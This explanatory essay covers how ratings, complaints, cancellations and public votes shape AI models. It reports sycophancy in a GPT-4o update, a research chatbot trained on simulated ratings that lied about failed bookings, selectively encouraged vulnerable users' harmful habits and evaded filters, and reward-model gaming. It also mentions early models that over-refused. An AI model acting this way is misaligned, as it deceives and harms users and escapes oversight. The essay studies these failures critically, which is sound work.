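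Adding a reward can weaken the existing ones even if their weights stay the same. In Meta's aggressive mix, helpfulness and safety kept their combined weight of 1.0, but with 0.3 added for hearts they made up only 77% of the total. OpenAI's account doesn't include its weights or a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from thumbs ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account, which attributes it to several changes combined, is more detailed and probably the better explanation, although OpenAI called it an early assessment.

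Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about the change in tone and style. But sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and none of the formal tests required for release measured it. The results of those tests were good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of these results despite the testers' concerns, and has since called this the wrong decision.

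The A/B test was not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs ratings and had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. A model that has learned to win approval is likely to do well on a test of approval even if its answers have not improved. Han and colleagues' proposal to use predicted hearts as a check before release has the same weakness for any model trained on hearts, though they recommend combining it with checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety.

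Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

It then promised to change how it approves new versions:

- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good.
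- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.
- Release notes describe known limitations, including those of small updates.

OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback. That's a sensible aim, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure and to trace to any one answer. None of these measures removes thumbs ratings from training. They mostly give people at the company more authority to overrule the ratings, which would have been enough to stop this update if the company had listened to the testers.

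### Learning to manipulate a few users

The GPT-4o update affected everyone, which is partly why OpenAI noticed it within days. A model that behaved badly only towards a few susceptible people would be much harder to catch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training on ratings can produce one. They worked with simulated users in four settings:

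- In therapy conversations, the user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling, and often wants permission to continue.
- In booking conversations, the user asks for a ticket, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing the error.
- In advice conversations, the user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking.
- In political conversations, the user's question reveals an opinion.

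A second language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers ranked the conversations by rating and counted the top sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They didn't ask the model for thumbs directly because models were bad at giving feedback only occasionally. Then they trained the chatbot with KTO, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

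The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model with safety training. It had almost always behaved well beforehand in every setting except advice. Within a few rounds, it told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of choices they were considering, and agreed with extreme political views. In one therapy conversation, it encouraged a pharmacist to take medication from work and sell it for gambling money. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

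At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad answers. In a second experiment on the therapy setting, only users whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot did. Even when these users made up 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The model could learn which users were gullible without being told. In a follow-up, the user profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned that people who liked red rewarded bad advice, unlike those who liked blue. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer from the conversation which group each user belonged to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the vulnerable users and, because it misjudged them, in 20% of conversations with the others.

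The obvious remedies didn't work well:

- Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. They did improve the model's results on standard tests, so it looked safer than it was.
- Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but none of the four versions that Williams and colleagues tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the outright lies, and the chatbot instead learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect.
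- Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely registered the change. For the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, they showed no difference from the original.

The natural objection is that no real person took part. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and some details are far-fetched, as they admit. The booking tool always fails, and users who take up a risky habit always have a good experience. They reply that they wanted to show such behaviour can emerge, and that this requires only a few real users who reward it. That is a reasonable claim about a service with millions of users. Some people do want a chatbot to approve of their drinking, and nobody can see a booking error that the chatbot hides. (Some may also give false ratings on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

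The 2% figure deserves more caution, because the labelling may exaggerate a small group's influence. If the top 6.25% of all conversations become thumbs-ups, and the vulnerable 2% of users give the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of the positive labels. In a real product, they would have that much influence only if they rated far more often than other people. Hearts at Meta were so rare that 2% of users, rating at the average rate, would leave about 20 per million prompts. It is unclear whether a reward model could learn to recognise these users from so few examples, though Meta's saw up to ten turns of conversation, which is often enough to tell that someone is lonely or eager to be told yes.

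I think the experiment is good evidence that training on ratings can teach a model to treat people differently according to what they reward, but weak evidence about how often this happens. Meta's live test doesn't settle the question, because Han and colleagues broke their results down by topic, and an average for "relationship support" could easily hide a small group of people who got bad advice. To look for such a group, a company would need to compare the model's answers to different kinds of people asking about the same thing, using conversations like those the model was trained on.

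### Using ratings to choose examples

By 2026, some of Meta's researchers had decided that predicted thumbs-ups were unsuitable as a direct training target. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found four problems with the thumbs:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and save it for the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore prefers long answers to questions.
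- They tend to press it at the end of a conversation, when people are exchanging thanks and compliments, which encourages flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model can score well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the answer.
- A user who is happy with an earlier answer may rate a later one generously, and the reward model learns to look at the earlier mood.

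The first two fit what Han and colleagues saw a year earlier, when the chatbot said goodbye more often and asked fewer questions. Rewards based on other behaviour can have the opposite effect, as they did when Cursor's Composer began asking too many questions.

Nie and colleagues still use thumbs ratings, but in a more limited way. The system writes several answers to a real user's message, and reward models score them. The main score comes from a reward model based on trained annotators' judgements, and predicted thumbs-ups only help with the ranking. The chatbot then learns to imitate the best answer. This gives it less room to exploit the predicted thumbs-ups, because it learns only from answers that an existing model has written and that the annotators' reward model scores highly.

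A reward model trained on annotators' judgments can fail too. For version 12, it scored the new answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. In the live test, engagement among people who used the characters fell by 2.9%. Meta took the gap as a sign that the chatbot had learned the reward model's quirks, and it now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. A similar rule could have helped OpenAI in April 2025.

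Meta is cautious about thumbs ratings but not about engagement, which the whole project is meant to increase. The other user signal it kept for ranking answers predicts whether the person will write back within ten minutes, and it counts someone who writes back to argue the same as someone who is enjoying the conversation.

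## How complaints and cancellations are read as evidence

Ratings can be used directly in training, but complaints and cancellations usually go to people, who have to decide whether anything is wrong. They can't judge that from the totals alone. Suppose the old version of a chatbot had 1 million users and 350 complaints in its last week, and the new version had 2 million users and 400 complaints in its first. The total rose, but the rate fell from 3.5 to 2 complaints per 10,000 users, so the new version may well be an improvement.

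To interpret a count of complaints, a company needs to know how many people could have complained and how many normally do. It usually knows the first number for its own products, but outsiders often know neither. The normal rate also depends on things other than quality, such as how hard the complaint form is to find.

### Pooling individual reports

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a way to collect complaints so that together they count as evidence about a system. Their proposal, aggregated individual reporting, has three parts:

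- Anyone whom a particular system affects can report a bad experience with it. For a chatbot, that could include users' relatives as well as the users.
- An administrator pools the reports over time and looks for patterns, such as a fault that keeps coming up.
- Some patterns trigger action. If a hospital finds that its AI note-taker keeps making errors in visits about pregnancy complications, for example, it tells the manufacturer and gives doctors temporary guidance.

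One model for reading complaints as evidence is VAERS, a system that US health agencies use to monitor vaccines. A single report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves very little, because some people would have developed it anyway. Officials investigate when reports about a vaccine arrive more often than expected.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a response. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from looking at the complaints together, even though academics have found worrying patterns in them.

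The response to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how complaints can be pooled informally. Users posted examples on X, where likes and reposts made the problem hard to miss, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. Their stories reached national magazines, but Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI as of June 2025. They suspect that Reddit's long personal accounts made the problem look like a series of individual misfortunes. The comparison is only suggestive, because the mental health problem was also much harder to fix than a bad update. Still, a fault that affects few people and doesn't produce amusing screenshots could easily go unnoticed.

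A company that collects reports about its own product can check them against its records and fix the product, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them private. An outside group can publish what it finds, but it has less information and often runs out of money. Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching, and found that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

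### Testing whether a group reports more than its share

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for finding groups that a system harms more than others. The administrator needs to know what share of users belongs to each group. Call that share m₀, and call the group's share of reports m. The administrator chooses a factor β and tests whether

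m > β × m₀

If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 1.5, the test looks for evidence that the group sends more than 15% of reports.

A group can send more reports without suffering more harm. Suppose a bank's chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 are over 70. The bank receives 500 reports of wrong answers, and 100 come from the over-70s. They make up 10% of users and send 20% of reports, twice their expected share. Two quite different situations would produce these numbers:

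| | The chatbot serves over-70s worse | Over-70s are more willing to report |
|---|---|---|
| Over-70s who got a wrong answer | 1,000 (10%) | 500 (5%) |
| Others who got a wrong answer | 4,000 (4.4%) | 4,500 (5%) |
| Affected over-70s who report it | 10% | 20% |
| Affected others who report it | 10% | 8.9% |
| Reports from over-70s | 100 | 100 |
| Reports from others | 400 | 400 |

The bank can't learn which situation it is in by collecting more reports. It needs other evidence, such as a check of randomly chosen conversations from each group. Without that, it has to assume how much willingness to report can vary.

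Dai and colleagues express the assumption as a number, b. It is the most that any group's number of reports per case of harm can exceed the average, as a multiple. If the test finds that a group sends at least β times its expected share of reports, then

relative risk ≥ β / b

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the over-70s send twice their share and b is 1.25, their risk is at least 1.6 times the average. If b is 2, the formula guarantees only that their risk is no lower than average, which is the second situation in the table.

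### How the evidence accumulates

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator will want to act as soon as there is enough evidence. But ordinary significance tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, so someone who repeats such a test every day until it gives a positive result will raise far too many false alarms.

Dai and colleagues tried several tests that avoid this problem, and the one that performed best overall works like a bet. For each group, the administrator starts with an imaginary balance of 1 and, after every report, multiplies it by

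1 + λ(x − βm₀)

Here x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't. The stake, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that the method adjusts as it runs.

With β = 1.5, m₀ = 10% and a stake of 0.4, a report from the group multiplies the balance by 1.34, and any other report multiplies it by 0.94. If exactly 15% of reports come from the group, the bet is fair, because 0.15 × 1.34 + 0.85 × 0.94 = 1. If 20% do, the balance tends to grow and typically passes 200 after about 590 reports.

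A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the game lasts. An administrator who watches 20 groups and flags any whose balance reaches 200 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even when checking after every report. This guarantee covers only whether a group is over-represented in the reports. Whether the group also suffers more harm still depends on b.

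### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk.

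The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, so their result looks better than it would have in early 2021. They reply that doctors' case studies were pointing to myocarditis by then, so officials could reasonably have chosen to look for it. VAERS also includes mandatory reports from health workers and manufacturers, which is a bigger difference from chatbot complaints because these reporters are better placed to recognise the problem than most chatbot users.

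The second dataset covered about 183,000 mortgage applicants turned down by three large US lenders in 2019. Dai and colleagues counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income. Nobody had reported these refusals, so the researchers simulated the reports. In one version, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report. In another, everyone reported, and in a third, applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to report.

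With β at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638, 519 and 403 reports in the first, second and third versions. The groups it flagged first had an actual risk of harm 65% to 70% above average. This held even in the third version, where one group sent 2.7 times the average number of reports per case of harm, far more than a β of 1.2 allows for. Raising β to 1.8 made the test much slower, and it needed about 4,600 reports in the third version and 16,400 in the first.

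These results are encouraging, but the simulated applicants didn't copy each other or coordinate. The standard version of the test treats reports as independent, so a few hundred fake accounts claiming to belong to one group could trigger it. The test also compares groups only with each other. A fault that harms everyone equally leaves each group's share of the reports unchanged, so the test could easily have missed the April 2025 GPT-4o update. To catch a fault like that, an administrator would have to notice that the overall rate of complaints had risen.

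### How many subscribers leave anyway

Cancellations also need to be compared with their normal rate, which is high for AI subscriptions. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied US credit and debit card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to April 2026. In that month, 2.9% of consumers were paying for at least one of these companies' services. Depending on the company, only 20% to 45% of paying customers were still paying after a year.

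If customers leave at a steady rate, a company that keeps 45% of them for a year loses about 6.4% each month, and one that keeps 20% loses about 12.5%. With 1 million subscribers, that is between 64,000 and 125,000 cancellations in an ordinary month. A protest that persuaded another 5,000 to leave would be hard to detect in the total, even though 5,000 angry letters would get plenty of attention.

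Other sources give lower rates. *State of Consumer AI 2025*, from the investment firm a16z, puts ChatGPT's retention of paying users at 68% after 12 months, which implies a loss of about 3% a month. Data from PNC Bank, described in CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, also showed little turnover. The sources may count different customers or treat returning customers differently. An outsider could therefore misjudge the normal number of cancellations by a factor of two, and that error may be larger than the number of cancellations a protest adds.

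Egan and colleagues found that customers switch more around major model releases, so a boycott that coincides with a rival's launch will look more successful than it is.

A better method is to compare people who cancel during a dispute with similar people who cancel at another time. YipitData, a market research firm, did this for YouTube TV, an American television service, after a channel blackout. Of the people who cancelled during the blackout, 10.3% joined a rival within 90 days, compared with 5.0% of a group from the previous year. Nearly half later returned to YouTube TV. The dispute probably sent some customers to rivals, but a count of cancellations would have overstated the lasting loss.

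### The protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers had asked for the model back. It restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers.

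The protest very probably caused the reversal. The timing fits, and FeedBagel's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and Other Older Models from ChatGPT* quotes a statement in which OpenAI gave the same explanation. But the protesters had other advantages besides their numbers. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60% at the start of 2026. Restoring an existing model was also a small concession compared with rebuilding GPT-5.

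OpenAI also writes, in *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*, that the protesters' feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. This claim is harder to assess, because rivals' products and OpenAI's own tests could have led to the same features. OpenAI also made the claim while announcing that it would retire GPT-4o for good, when it had good reason to show that it had listened. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March.

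The main evidence for retiring GPT-4o was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could choose between models. If OpenAI calculated the percentage from all its users, and one in twenty of them paid, then 2% of the people who could choose GPT-4o did so. The figure can't show how many free users would have chosen it, because they didn't have the option. Even 2% is a small minority, though, and maintaining an old model takes resources.

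*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) identifies two main reasons people joined the protest. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Losing the choice of model then turned private grievances into a protest about fairness.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,400 posts by theme. About 15% described people's experiences with GPT-4o, and slightly more were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Much of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI had behaved, which a better model wouldn't necessarily fix. These percentages are shares of posts, not of users, and one devoted user can write hundreds of posts.

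Protesters also complained that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested whether the models had lost empathy and concluded that they hadn't. It suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment. Grief may explain many protesters' reactions, but not those of people whose work depended on the model. Users can also be wrong about why a product feels worse but right that it no longer suits them.

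It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have given the protesters what they wanted. They were honest and knew the product well, and their feedback was good evidence that they would miss GPT-4o. It was much weaker evidence that the model was good for them, because GPT-4o was known for pleasing people and some of them had become attached to it for that reason.

### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT began in early February 2026 as a political campaign to get people to cancel ChatGPT. According to Analytics Insight's *AI Outrage Sparks 'QuitGPT' Movement as Users Ditch ChatGPT Paid Plans*, one early grievance was that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political group supporting President Trump. The campaign grew much larger at the end of the month, when OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks just after its rival Anthropic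 had refused the Pentagon's terms.

The campaign's own count rose quickly from an early figure of 17,000 pledges on its website. By 2 March it claimed more than 1.5 million people (Farrant, 2026, *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal*), and the organisers later put the total at 4.5 million in an interview titled *Raving Against the Machine*. But the larger totals combined cancellations, sign-ups and social media shares. Someone who signed the pledge and shared two posts might count three times without ever having used ChatGPT. Even if all 4.5 million were separate users, they would be about 0.5% of the more than 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

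Independent data show a real reaction, but a smaller one than the organisers claim. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, the day OpenAI announced the deal, US users deleted the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the previous day's rate. Over the first four days, the average rate was three times that of the previous 30 days. The organisers cite an increase of almost 600%, about double the first-day increase Sensor Tower estimated, though they may have used a different period.

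An increase that large is very unlikely to be chance, but use of the app changed much less. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but many people use work tools less at weekends. Compared with the previous week, the number was down only 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday.

People can delete the app and keep paying, or keep using the website, so uninstalls don't measure cancellations. The organisers estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. For every 10 million subscribers, a normal monthly loss of 3% to 6% is 300,000 to 600,000 people. An extra 200,000 cancellations would probably stand out in a single month, but would be hard to detect from outside if they were spread over half a year.

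The best independent check covers a longer period. YipitData's *ChatGPT Claude dual subscriber retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025. Among those who hadn't also been paying for Anthropic's Claude, 80.4% were still subscribed to ChatGPT six months later. The earlier figure of 68% a year would imply about 82% over six months, so there is little sign of a mass departure. The comparison is rough because the panel misses some cancellations and established subscribers tend to stay longer than new ones. Among people who had been paying for both, 72.5% kept ChatGPT. Already having an alternative would make a boycott easier to join, but they may also have got tired of paying for two chatbots.

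Claude gained from the episode. On 2 March, Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time. But Anthropic's refusal had brought it a lot of publicity, and Lee mentions that a new feature for importing a chatbot's memories made switching easier. OpenAI had also retired GPT-4o two weeks before the deal, and some of that model's admirers may have been leaving anyway. In April, 2.4% of US consumers were paying OpenAI and 0.5% were paying Anthropic.

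As for what OpenAI changed, the organisers point out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a staff meeting he had handled the deal badly. This admission did not change the deal itself, and because he made it to staff, he may have been responding to employees as much as to customers.

The boycotters did not represent ChatGPT's users, but they didn't need to, because they were objecting to OpenAI's politics and military work rather than the quality of ChatGPT's answers. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT can reasonably object to its military use. But a boycott gives paying users more influence, because OpenAI loses no subscription income when free users leave. Egan and colleagues found that Americans earning over $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay for an AI service as those earning under $50,000.

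## How public votes are turned into rules for a model

A public vote on a model's rules can be more specific than complaints or cancellations, which leave the company to work out what to change. Anthropic and OpenAI each describe how they want their models to behave in a document, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec, and both have asked members of the public what it should contain. Someone still has to choose the voters, decide what they vote on, count the votes, edit the winning statements and decide whether to use them, and each of these steps can change the result.

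### Choosing the voters and the statements

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public participation in technology, to have Americans write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey firm recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The firm's tools did not allow matching by race.

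The organisers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In trials without this filter, people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That seems optimistic, since the filter would probably have excluded the other 42%, along with anyone who had heard of ChatGPT but never talked about it, and a chatbot's rules can affect these people too.

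Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them drawn from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Only 275 statements remained after moderation. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks, which few people would object to. It also removed statements it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model could not report anything. But whether an AI should report crimes is also a moral question, and the public did not get to decide it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the project, lists such judgement calls in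 unusual detail and acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with them.

### How Polis scores a statement

Polis can rank statements by their support across different groups instead of their total support. It compares everyone's votes, places people who vote alike near each other on a map, and divides the map into groups. In Anthropic's exercise it found two. For each group, it then estimates the chance that a member would agree with a statement, and multiplies the estimates together:

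score = Π (agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

Π means the product over all groups, and "agree" and "votes" are the numbers within each group. Adding 1 to "agree" and 2 to "votes" stops a handful of votes from counting for too much. If three people in a group have voted and all three agree, the estimate is 4/5, or 80%, instead of 100%.

Suppose there are two groups, one with 1,000 voters and one with 100, and everyone votes on two statements:

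| | Agree in large group | Agree in small group | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 900 of 1,000 | 20 of 100 | 84% | 0.19 |
| Statement B | 650 of 1,000 | 65 of 100 | 65% | 0.42 |

Statement A scores 901/1,002 × 21/102, or about 0.90 × 0.21 = 0.19. Statement B scores 651/1,002 × 66/102, or about 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42. Statement B's score is more than twice as high, even though statement A is far more popular overall.

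This is a form of bridging, which counts support only to the extent that it comes from people who usually disagree. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, designed the score so that one small group united against a statement could keep it from ranking highly. The protection works by giving each vote in a small group more weight. Ten more supporters in the small group would raise statement A's score from 0.19 to 0.27, while ten more in the large group would raise it by only 0.002. A minority therefore gets something close to a veto, whether or not its objection is reasonable.

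Polis groups people by how they vote, so a minority in the ordinary sense may not get this protection. If disabled people vote like everyone else on most statements, they will be spread across the groups, and others in each group can outvote them on the few statements where they differ.

The score also depends on how many groups there are. A statement with 85% support in every group scores about 0.72 with two groups, 0.61 with three and 0.44 with five. A cut-off that makes sense for two groups can therefore be much too strict for five.

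Anthropic's cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in both groups. Both statements in the table would have failed. The cut-off came from matching the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not from a standard of consensus. The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution, then accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They wanted a similar length because they knew that training worked with a document of that size. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, the public's would have included less popular statements.

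### From statements to a trained model

The organisers merged statements that made similar points, such as three about racism, sexism and discrimination that became one principle. Merging prevents an idea from gaining weight just because several people submitted it, but it also discards evidence that many people cared about it. Anthropic wasn't sure merging was the right choice.

They then reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting set of instructions shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's constitution but put more emphasis on impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities.

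The process excluded some of the most contested questions. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, but neither had enough support in both groups. The final constitution also had no rules for resolving conflicts between its principles. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and suggest that public participation could overcome partisan divides, but their evidence for this is weak because general statements are easy to agree with. For example, two people can both want an honest chatbot but disagree about whether it should tell a dying man that his children have stopped speaking to each other.

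To train a model on the principles, the researchers used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model, instead of paid raters, reads two answers to a question and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, which then trains the chatbot. The researchers trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

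Early versions of both models were irritating. One replied to "hey" by apologising for its previous harmful responses. The training had put too much weight on avoiding harm, so the researchers reduced that weight until the models behaved sensibly. No participant had voted on this weight, though it clearly affected how the models treated people.

### What the public's constitution changed

The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability. The reduction was small overall but larger for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

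The results for safety are less clear. Huang and colleagues report that the standard model scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, enough to win about 53 comparisons in 100, and they call the difference only just statistically significant. However, a table in the same paper labels the score "harmfulness", which would put the public model ahead. Anthropic's post reports no significant difference.

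The public model was more willing than the standard model to answer questions that have a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public model declined political opinion questions more often, so its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which is different from one that shares their opinions, so the lower similarity isn't necessarily a failure.

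None of these tests measured whether the public model followed the public's principles. Both models also trained on the same questions, which Anthropic thinks was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little relevance to those questions. The experiment is good evidence that a different constitution produces a somewhat different model, but weaker evidence that the model changed in the ways participants wanted.

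### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers rather than write rules. All could read English, and roughly a third were in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 questions on which people might reasonably disagree. For each question, participants ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and rated a list of criteria, to which they could add their own.

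Asking people to judge concrete answers tests their views better than asking whether they agree with a statement such as "AI should be respectful". But OpenAI chose the questions and used AI models to write all the answers, so people couldn't vote for a kind of answer that wasn't among the four offered.

The participants never read the Model Spec. To find out whether they agreed with it, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by the Spec's rules. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

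If the 80% figure refers to pairs of answers, two random rankings would agree 50% of the time. Four answers make six pairs, so 80% means agreeing on about five. As OpenAI points out, the ranker had also learned from human preferences during its earlier training, so it might have agreed with people even without reading the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the rules.

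OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways:

- A model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants.
- A researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

The first method can handle far more responses, but the second picked up things the first missed. In one conversation, for instance, the researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't correct any misunderstandings.

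### What OpenAI accepted and refused

The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review, which also considered safety, existing plans and whether a change was practical. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the survey, lists the main decisions:

| What many participants supported | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or party | Adopted as a clarification |
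| Political content tailored to particular people | Refused |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred |

The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) released on 27 October matches this list. It includes the new political wording and still rules out tailored persuasion and, in most contexts, erotica. The accepted change was modest because the old wording already allowed general political persuasion. The October version also covers unstated suicidal intent, as the researcher's reading of the survey suggested, but OpenAI had other safety work under way and might have made that change anyway.

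OpenAI refused tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. Participants had judged one conversation at a time, which makes this risk hard to see. Someone might like a chatbot's letter to one undecided neighbour but object to a campaign that sends a different letter to every voter in the country. The argument is good, and the people who would receive the letters had no say in the survey, but a company could make a similar argument against almost any result it disliked.

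The decision on erotica is more like a postponement. According to OpenAI, many users and developers had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since the first Model Spec came out in May 2024. The survey added to the evidence that people wanted one, but the company said it needed more research and product work to introduce the mode responsibly.

OpenAI also says that it is less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The lower rules are defaults, such as the chatbot's tone, which users can often change by asking. Users can't override the higher rules, which include the bans on tailored political persuasion and erotica. So the public has the least influence over the rules that users can't change themselves.

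### Turning the survey into scores

OpenAI later reused the survey to score models' answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the criteria into a checklist for each of 986 questions. The full checklists have about 15 criteria each, some of which conflict. The short ones have at most four. The researchers used a language model to help choose criteria that were highly rated and compatible with each other.

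Shortening a list can favor one side of a disagreement. One question was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted an answer that kept to economics and avoided moral commentary, while others wanted it to discuss the effects on women. The short list kept the request to discuss the effects on women and dropped the request to keep to economics. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views in the sample.

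The full checklists also give more weight to ideas that many people rated. Each criterion counts in proportion to its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. Participants didn't see the criteria others had written, so each original suggestion had only its author's rating.

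To test the checklists, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the questions. People preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, whether or not they had helped write the criteria. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. They therefore predict the group's preferences reasonably well, but predict one person's choice only slightly better than chance.

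### Whether the model follows the rule

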